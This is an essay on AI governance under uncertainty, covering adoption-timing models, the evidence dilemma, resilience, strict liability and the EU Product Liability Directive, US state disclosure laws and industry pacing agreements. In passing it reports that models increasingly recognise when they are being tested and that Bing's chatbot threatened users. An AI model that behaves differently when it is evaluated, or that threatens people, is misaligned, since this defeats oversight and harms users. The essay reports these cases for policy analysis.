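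In one illustration, there is initially a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years, or nearly 60 if the technology improves faster. Faster improvement slows adoption because, in the model, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. If the damage would be small compared with the benefits, however, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

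Firms adopt a new technology too early when they ignore part of the damage it does, and they sometimes start with the wrong industries. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI that floods social media with disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. They show that governments can improve outcomes by barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until it has a longer track record.

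Their case for patience depends on people learning at the same rate however little they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and instead assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the economy using the technology. In his model, rapid adoption is best if people can abandon the technology later. With a harm of 25 per period, immediate adoption everywhere is worthwhile up to about a 57% chance of harm, compared with 40% if nothing could be learned. A planner may therefore want to try a technology even when they expect it to do more harm than good.

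Gans finds that if people cannot abandon the technology, it can be best to adopt it only partly at first. Suppose the harm is the same 25 per period but now permanent, with a 30% chance of being real. Society then does best to start with about 78% of the economy and extend the technology to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This yields 5.2, only slightly more than the 5 from adopting it everywhere at the start, because most of the benefit of learning disappears when people cannot act on bad news.

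Which assumption is better depends on the harm. A laboratory can test whether an AI model gives useful advice on making a biological weapon, but not what AI will do to elections. A country that waits can also learn from countries that did not. The drug thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. The United States escaped most of the damage because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at its drug regulator, kept asking the manufacturer for more data until doctors in Germany and Australia, where the drug was on sale, had found the cause. If every country had waited, regulators would have learned much less from the delay.

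*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends a cap on how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows. A developer with better information may go more slowly but not faster, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that slowing down in this way cannot leave society worse off on average. So the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer knows or how greedy it is, which is useful if developers hide evidence. It does need its own estimate of the benefits and harms, and under real ignorance that estimate may be little better than a guess.

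### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls this problem in AI policy the "evidence dilemma". AI improves from month to month, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report recommends no particular policy.

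Evidence is slow to arrive partly because tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do afterwards, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Developers also keep much of what they know to themselves. But an early rule can go wrong because the technology changes. For example, some governments decide which models to regulate by the computing power used in training, but developers have since found that a model also improves if it uses more computing power while answering, which such a rule does not count.

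The harm from regulating too early therefore depends on how easily governments can undo a rule, just as the harm from releasing a technology too early depends on how easily people can undo the technology. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a guaranteed way to read private messages. Court rulings and executive action undid those policies, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The restrictions were a mistake that the country could correct, though it took years. A mistaken rule would do less harm if it lapsed unless lawmakers renewed it.

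Bengio and colleagues note that even if the evidence were complete, competition and harms that fall on outsiders would still distort developers' choices. Oil companies, for example, had good forecasts of global warming and kept selling oil.

### When a demand for evidence is a way to delay

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models and said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues think this standard can prevent the evidence from appearing. Developers choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study the harms that are easy to measure, and many of them have worked for AI companies or accepted funding from them. A government that relies on existing evidence will therefore overlook some harms because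 nobody was able to find them.

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries demand evidence to gain time. In 1965, during the debate over smoking, a doctor told Congress that it should "take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". They compare this with very similar remarks about AI. S.J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

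The resemblance shows only that people can abuse the argument. By 1965 the evidence that smoking caused cancer was already strong, whereas nobody has comparable evidence about the effects of AI over several decades. A better test of sincerity is whether someone who asks for evidence supports measures that would produce it. Casper and colleagues mainly criticize an article by 17 researchers, five of whom had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those researchers called for incident reporting and more testing, but they did not say what governments should require.

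Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register large models or report accidents. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but say it is a reason to introduce registration and reporting sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. The worked example supports them. Waiting a period to learn whether the permanent harm is real raises the expected value from 5 to 7, whereas learning it before release, with no delay, would raise it to 0.7 × 20 = 14. Early evidence is therefore worth 9 to society, and the same evidence a period late is worth only 2.

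Such rules would also remove a reason for strategic ignorance. Lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because the documents may later appear in court. If the law required every developer to write them down, following that advice would be illegal. Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model practically negligible. That may be too optimistic for small firms, though most of their proposals apply only to developers of the most advanced systems.

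None of this requires governments to wait until somebody has been hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at Governor Newsom's request, counts simulations, test attacks on a system and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with observed harm. It gives the internet as an example of how early technical choices can last long after people have recognised their risks.

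### What staged release and monitoring can show

Staged release means giving a technology to a few users first and to more as evidence comes in. Suppose society releases the technology in the example to a tenth of its users, benefits and harm shrink in proportion, and the trial is certain to show whether the permanent harm is real. Staged release is then worth 6.8, almost as much as the 7 from waiting and more than the 5 from releasing the technology to everyone at once.

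Waiting to regulate until harms appear works well when they appear quickly and investigators can trace them to the product. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of chatbots that developers had trained to sound warm. The chatbots' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, although their scores on standard tests hardly changed. People could find this fault by watching the chatbots in use. A developer can then withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that anyone can download.

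The number of users limits what a trial can show about rare harms. If 1,000 people use a product and none are harmed, we can be 95% sure only that it harms fewer than about 3 in 1,000. If a million people use it and none are harmed, the limit falls to about 3 in a million. Companies that release software widely can therefore find rare faults quickly.

More users cannot make up for lack of time, however. A million people who use a product for a year provide no direct evidence of what it does to someone after 20 years. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a side effect may become visible only after enough time has passed, whatever the scale of use. With the figures in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a careful observer who at first saw a 20% chance that a disaster was coming would lower it to about 18% after two years without one, and to 8% after about 20 years.

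Some slow harms have early signs. Scientists could measure lead in the air and in people's blood before they knew how much damage it was doing to children. But they have to know what to measure, so they can miss harms nobody thought to look for, which may be the worst ones.

Effects on a whole society are harder still, because a small trial does not show what happens when everyone uses a technology. One student with an AI tutor may get ahead of the class, but not every student can. Releasing a technology in some places before others allows comparisons for a while, but once everyone has it, there is nobody left to compare them with. Facebook opened to one American college after another from 2004, and the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used the differences in timing to show that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. They published their results in 2022,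 when Facebook had billions of users, and their method could detect only the effects of the first few years.

If a small trial reveals nothing because the harm is too slow to appear, the plan in the example is worth only 0.5, since society has given up most of the benefits and learned nothing. If officials then mistake the lack of observed harm for proof of safety and release the technology to everyone, the plan is worth −4. A staged release is therefore useful only if its stages last long enough for the harm to appear, and no developer is likely to accept stages that last decades.

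### Resilience

People can prepare for a harm even if they cannot learn about it in time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, a society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working. They prefer it to restrictions on who may build or release AI, which they call nonproliferation.

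Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no exact rules for calculating the probability of one, so estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that governments should choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

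*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay, applies the argument to particular threats. Software that finds security flaws far faster than people can has been free for years, and defenders have used it to repair their systems. Governments can guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. According to the essay, restrictions on AI models would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best ones, and a single leak or cheaper training method could defeat the restrictions and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared.

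In the worked example, resilience that halved the permanent harm would make immediate release worth 12.5, compared with 7 for waiting. This benefit doesn't depend on learning anything by waiting, which is the main attraction of resilience under ignorance. Resilience also requires less foresight, because a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack that nobody predicted.

But the case for resilience assumes that society will survive the shock and can recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about probabilities, if sound, also mean that nobody can show the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is negligible. They largely set that possibility aside because they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. Someone who doubts that forecast has less reason to rely on recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that some resilience measures,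 such as encouraging open release of models, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and that governments should be ready to change course.

A few months may also be worth more than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest if people spend them preparing. They concede part of this, saying that tests before release could give defenders a head start. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, reaches a similar position from a different starting point. It sees a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about what it will do, and argues that governments should now build the capacity to act so that they can choose later. Both proposals require governments to spend money before a crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States has done little of this, because it takes many agencies working together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict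 a few companies.

Resilience also doesn't change developers' incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this means the public pays to protect itself from risks the companies create. Suppose the possible harm is 200 instead of 50, and the public manages to halve it. The expected harm is then 30, so release is still worth 20 − 30 = −10 to society. A developer that bears a tenth of the remaining harm expects to gain 20 − 3 = 17, so it will release the technology anyway.

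## Arguments from incentives for liability, disclosure and agreed limits

Building resilience does not change developers' payoffs. People who think incentives cause the harm want governments to change those payoffs, and some say governments can do so without forecasting the technology. O'Reilly, Strauss and colleagues (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, accept Collingridge's warning that nobody can reliably predict how a technology will develop. But they say one class of AI risk is generally knowable in advance, the risk that arises when what earns a company money differs from what serves the public.

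### Following the money

Their main evidence comes from Amazon. Shoppers trust its search to put the best products first, and they keep clicking the top results even when sellers have paid for those positions. On average, the advertised products that people clicked most were 17% more expensive and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. Amazon replied that the research overstated limited data and that the company clearly labels its advertisements.

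People did foresee this kind of conflict. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, who were then building Google as students, wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be inherently biased towards advertisers. Their prediction was right about the direction of the bias, but it did not stop Google from later earning most of its money from advertising.

The argument also assumes that companies will act on such an incentive, and many do. Almond and van Erp (2020), in *Regulation and Governance versus Criminology*, report that economic motives predominate in many studies of whether firms obey the law. But it is hard to predict when companies will act. By O'Reilly and colleagues' own account, the big platforms served their users very well for years and changed when growth slowed.

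The weakest step is inferring the harm from the incentive. A company that is not liable for harm to other people leaves it out of its decision, as the additive company did. Someone who knows its payoffs can therefore predict that it will sell, but not whether the harm is 30, 3,000 or zero. Nobody in 1930 could have learned from General Motors' accounts that its refrigerants would damage the ozone layer, but people could have predicted that the producers would be slow to stop if the refrigerants proved harmful.

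This is still useful to a regulator with time to examine only ten products out of a hundred. The regulator should start with the products whose makers would bear the smallest share of any harm, because those makers have the least reason to look for it themselves.

O'Reilly and colleagues want companies to disclose how they make money from their algorithms, and want open standards that let customers switch, so that many firms share the gains from AI. More competition would probably help with a problem like Amazon's, but it could worsen a race to build dangerous AI. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting the same resources among more firms makes a catastrophe more likely. To choose between more and less competition, a government has to know which harm to fear most, and that takes the kind of forecast that the argument from incentives was supposed to make unnecessary.

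### Matching the remedy to the company

Changing a company's payoffs works only if its payoffs explain its conduct. In 1980 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz, who had interviewed American regulators and managers, described three reasons companies break the law. An "amoral calculator" breaks it when doing so is profitable. A "political citizen" breaks it because its managers think the rule is unreasonable. An "organisationally incompetent" company means to obey, but its managers do not know what is going on or cannot control it. Regulators need to respond differently to each type, and they can do damage by choosing the wrong response.

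| Type of company | Nearest explanation of risk-taking | Response that suits it | Result of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral calculator | Incentive | Penalties | If the regulator only gives advice, the company ignores it |
| Political citizen | Value | Negotiation | If the regulator punishes, the company fights back and a bad rule may survive |
| Organisationally incompetent | Ignorance | Education and help | If the regulator only fines, the company may pay and leave the fault in place |

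Suppose ten companies sell the additive, each causing a net loss of 21. Six are misinformed and would stop if they saw the evidence. The other four have seen it and would stop only if they were liable. Publishing the evidence without imposing liability would leave four sellers and a loss of 84, while imposing liability without publishing the evidence would leave six sellers and a loss of 126, at least until the first victims sue.

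Now suppose the regulator bans the additive and a company protests that the harm to others is 5, not 30. If the company is right, each sale the ban prevents would have been worth 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 to society. If the company is wrong, each sale the regulator allows loses society 21. The regulator should therefore give way only if it is more than 84% sure that the company is right.

Scholz (1997) later tested these ideas on workplace safety in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*. He reports that American workplaces became safer after inspectors imposed penalties, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. He thinks the inspections worked because they alerted managers to dangers they had overlooked, and managers wanted to avoid the cost of accidents. This fits incompetence better than calculation. But the fines were tiny, so the result does not show that a large fine would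 have no effect on a company that stood to make a large profit.

Pearce and Tombs (1990), in *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, reject the view that companies mostly need advice, and say that neither logic nor evidence supports it. There may be a few calculating firms among many ordinary ones. This would fit a review of 33 long-term studies, described in Simpson and van Rooij's *The Criminology of Regulation* (2026), in which a small number of firms seemed to account for a disproportionate share of detected violations. But inspectors probably watch known offenders more closely, so they would catch them more often even if all firms behaved alike.

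A regulator that can't tell whether a company broke a rule knowingly or out of ignorance can begin with advice, punish companies that don't respond, and forgive them when they improve. Scholz found that workplace inspectors who worked this way reduced injuries more efficiently than those who relied on punishment alone. The responses also help the regulator tell the two kinds of company apart, because one that didn't know about a fault will usually fix it when told. But this takes several encounters with the same company, and a catastrophe may leave no second chance. With a dangerous technology, the regulator has to learn what it can from how companies handle minor breaches.

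### Negligence, strict liability and the incentive to find out

Liability could change incentives without a forecast, as O'Reilly and colleagues aim to do, because a company that must pay for whatever harm appears has a reason to look for it. Courts use two main rules. Under negligence, a company pays only if the court finds it took too little care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

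Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, shows that both strict liability and negligence can lead to the right amount of care. In the earlier example, a firm that spends *x* on safety cuts the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*). With 100 units of harm at stake, the best amount for society is 9. A strictly liable firm will spend 9 because that minimizes its total expected cost, which is 9 for safety plus 10 in damages. Under a negligence rule with a standard of 9, the firm will also spend 9, because it then owes no damages.

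Strict liability and negligence lead companies to release different numbers of products. If a release is worth 15, a strictly liable firm expects 15 − 19 = −4 and does not release the product. Under negligence the firm expects 15 − 9 = 6 and releases it, leaving the public to bear an expected harm of 10. Courts also need to know more under negligence, since they must work out that 9 was the right amount to spend on care, and with a new technology they may have no idea.

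The rules also give companies different incentives to learn about danger. Suppose the accident would do harm of either 100 or 4, with equal odds, and a test would show which. A company that knows the harm should spend 9 on care in the first case and 1 in the second. One that doesn't should spend about 6.2, based on the average harm of 52. The test lowers the expected total cost of care and accidents from 13.4 to 11, so it is worth 2.4 to society, but its value to the company depends on the rule.

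| Rule | Company spends if uninformed | Company spends on average if informed | What the test is worth to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 6.2, and pays for accidents | 5, and pays for accidents | 2.4 |
| Negligence, judged by what the company knew | 6.2 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Negligence, judged by how dangerous the product really was | 9, to be safe either way | 5 | 4 |

If the test costs 2, it benefits society, but a company will skip it if the court will consider only what the company knew. If the test costs 3, it isn't worth its cost to society, but a company will run it anyway if the court will consider the actual danger. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises earlier work by Shavell and by Louis Kaplow, which found more generally that strict liability gives the right incentive to learn about a risk,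 while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule.

Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that the result may not hold when companies can buy insurance. A company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can insure itself at an average price. If a test shows that the product is dangerous, its insurance will cost more. A cautious company may then prefer not to know under either rule, even if the test is free.

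### Harm that nobody could have discovered

European law combines strict liability with an excuse for unavoidable ignorance. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered, either when it released the product or while the product was under its control. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

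The word "objective" makes the defence depend on what anyone could have discovered, not on what the manufacturer knew. A company has no defence if it skipped an affordable test that would have revealed the defect, or if its engineers knew of the defect and never told its managers. The makers of CFCs would have had a defence in 1930, but the sellers of leaded petrol would have struggled to claim one, since a chemist had warned of lead dust in the streets before the first sale. A company that can update its software still controls it, so an AI developer has to keep looking for defects after release.

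The manufacturers of a new product often do or pay for much of the research on it, as Ethyl did with leaded petrol, so they can influence what is known about it. A developer that paid for little research on the dangers of its technology, and kept the results private, could help create the ignorance that later excuses it. This is a particular worry for AI, because scientists do not yet have reliable ways of testing how an advanced system will behave.

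Article 18 lets countries depart from the defence. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that Finland will keep excluding it altogether, as it has long done. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed, and Germany's draft law leaves out genetically engineered products. According to the chart *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a new exception must be specific, justified and proportionate, and the country must notify the European Commission. National laws were still incomplete just before the deadline. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

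If nobody could have discovered a harm, making the company pay for it would not have made the company more careful. It would compensate the victims and give companies a reason to fund research that makes more harms discoverable, but it would also discourage some products worth having. Finland's choice to impose this liability makes most sense where companies can do a lot to advance the science.

The Directive also addresses companies that hide what they know. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this.

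### Where liability fails

Strict liability works well in the examples because the victim always sues promptly and the company always pays. Many harms from a widely used technology are spread too thinly across victims for this to happen. In Shavell's example, an accident does 100 units of harm, a lawsuit costs the victim 200, and the accident is certain unless the company spends 1 to cut its probability to 1%. If victims were sure to sue, the company would spend the 1, and the total expected cost, including harm and the lawsuit, would be 1 + 0.01 × (100 + 200) = 4. But no victim would spend 200 to recover 100, so the company does nothing and the accident happens. Victims can share the cost of a lawsuit if they sue as a group.

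Group lawsuits do not solve the problem of proving the cause. If a product raises the risk of a common cancer from 10% to 12% among a million users, it causes 20,000 of the 120,000 cases, or one in six. A court that requires each patient to show that the product probably caused the illness will rule against all 120,000.

Delay weakens the incentive even when victims can prove their case. A company that discounts the future at 10% a year treats a harm of 100 in thirty years as a harm of about 6 today. In the safety example, it would spend about 1.4 instead of 9. A government that discounted the same harm at 2% would want the company to spend 6.4. European claims also normally expire after ten years, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

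A company may also cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose an accident would do 10,000 units of harm, but the company has only 100 to lose. It will spend 9 on safety, which leaves a 10% chance of an accident. The best amount is 99, which leaves a 1% chance. Raising the damages to 100,000 would change nothing, because the company would be bankrupt either way. Even the richest AI companies could not pay for a pandemic, and after a large enough catastrophe there would be no courts to enforce payment. Article 8 of the Directive allows countries to compensate victims of insolvent companies from other funds, which helps the victims but does not strengthen the company's incentive to prevent accidents.

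One response is to make developers buy insurance against catastrophes, so that an insurer with more to lose checks their precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recommends a single specialised insurer for the few leading AI developers, ideally one that they own together, and would bar each company from insuring itself. Its author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea. He acknowledges cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged them to comply only superficially and hide information. An insurer's capital is also limited, so the largest harms would still exceed what anyone could pay.

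For these harms, governments have to act before the accident. Scholz observes that companies usually discover a product's commercial value long before anyone knows its harms, and that this knowledge benefits everyone, so no single company has enough reason to produce it. Drug regulators deal with this by refusing to approve a medicine until its maker has tested it. No American state has gone that far with AI, but three have passed laws that require developers to disclose information.

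### Disclosure, audits and whistleblowers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* made the historical case for such laws in June 2025. It used tobacco and oil as examples of industries whose own researchers understood a danger while the companies told the public otherwise. It favoured letting developers report on their own work and having outsiders check those reports. California's law, SB 53, followed within months.

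According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report such incidents. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

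New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is less than the smallest company covered by the law earns in a day. A company that acted as an amoral calculator would pay the fine if it expected a report to delay a profitable release. If Scholz's findings apply to AI, even a small penalty may still help when managers have overlooked a problem, because it makes them look for it. The fine is therefore about right if violations come from oversight but far too small if they come from calculation, and the evidence about AI companies does not clearly favour the first explanation.

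The comparison with tobacco supports disclosure more strongly than the comparison with oil does. Cigarette companies hid what they knew about addiction, which smokers could have acted on. Half of the ExxonMobil forecasts were already public, and publishing them changed little. Leaders of AI companies already say in public that their products may be dangerous, but outsiders lack details such as test results, near misses and how often safeguards have failed. Insurers, courts and regulators could use these details even if most customers never read them.

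Disclosure rules can reduce secrecy, but they can't reveal what nobody in the company has found out. A duty to test and publish the results can reduce strategic ignorance, but neither measure helps with a danger that today's tests would miss.

Whistleblower rules apply where an employee knows something that the company won't report. *A Public Calling for Private Employees* quotes an estimate that private-sector employees detect and prevent more crime than regulators, police and auditors combined. Employees revealed, for instance, that the blood-testing company Theranos was endangering patients. Legal protection makes speaking up less risky, but employees of AI companies often own shares that would fall in value if they spoke, and no law compensates them for the loss. Whistleblowers also can't help when seeing a danger would require combining what several people know, as in Gogoll's insurance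 company.

Audits can find such dangers if the auditors are allowed to look everywhere. They are much weaker if the company chooses the auditor, pays for the work and approves the findings, as the makers of leaded petrol arranged with the US Bureau of Mines. Amodei's company, Anthropic, proposes that governments set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access to the models. It also says that transparency alone is no longer enough, and wants the government to be able to block the release of a dangerous model. That power would apply even to a company that knew of the danger and reported it honestly but still meant to release the model.

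### What an agreement to slow down needs

Disclosure tells rivals and governments what a company is doing but doesn't remove its fear of losing the race. The companies' own 2026 proposals would remove that fear by slowing everyone at once. On 3 September, the legislators who sponsored the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to start immediately with a pacing agreement that they would negotiate together and that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said that they did not want the agreement to replace legislation, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

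Whether a voluntary agreement is enough depends on the payoffs. In the race where winning is worth 10, a catastrophe is a loss of 90, and the developers estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe, a company gains 5 by breaking the agreement while its rival keeps it. To deter this, the penalty must be more than 10 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and more than 50 if they catch a tenth. A voluntary agreement has no such penalty. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, the race is a stag hunt, and inspection without penalties might be enough.

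The agreement also has to include every company that could win. If one stays out, the others' restraint improves its chances, so they will be reluctant to join. AI developers would want assurances about one another, and eventually about companies in China, much as DuPont wanted assurances about European producers of CFCs.

The members also need a limit that inspectors can measure. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups mostly broke their promises when they did not know where the catastrophe began, and nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous. A penalty that begins at a published limit gives companies a definite line, but the line may be in the wrong place, and companies will look for ways to advance that the limit does not cover. A waiting period before a company is allowed to use a new model to help build its successor is easier to define than a limit on intelligence, but inspectors would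 need to see how the company uses its models internally.

Finally, the companies may need the government's permission to agree to slow down. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to produce less, because such agreements usually raise prices. A pact to slow down could look similar, so its members would be safer with a law that authorised it.

### Who gains from the rules

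The similarity also underlies a common objection, that leading companies want regulation because it will protect them from competitors. The economist George Stigler made this objection in a general form in 1971. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* contrasts his theory, that governments regulate mainly to promote private interests, with Andrei Shleifer's more recent view that the growth of regulation in the twentieth century was an efficient way of controlling business.

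The size of the advantage depends on the type of rule. If an annual audit costs $10 million, it takes 2% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research, and only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, so small start-ups would pay nothing. The cost would be largest, relative to revenue, for a company just above the threshold, which is also the kind of company most likely to challenge the leaders.

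Liability, by contrast, is harder on large companies, because a start-up with few assets has little to lose in court. A large company that wanted only to hold back its competitors would therefore prefer compulsory audits to strict liability. Penalties that rise with revenue, which Anthropic also proposes, are likewise harder on large companies. To judge whether a company is seeking protection from competition, a regulator can look at whether it supports the rules that would cost it most.

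Evidence that a company would gain from a rule does not show that the rule is bad. DuPont expected to profit from the limits on CFCs, and the limits were still right. A race to build dangerous AI might be safer with fewer competitors, though customers would then face the concentrated power that worries O'Reilly and colleagues. The objection is strongest against detailed rules that the leading companies help write and lawmakers seldom revisit, because a company that profits from a rule will defend it long after the evidence has changed.
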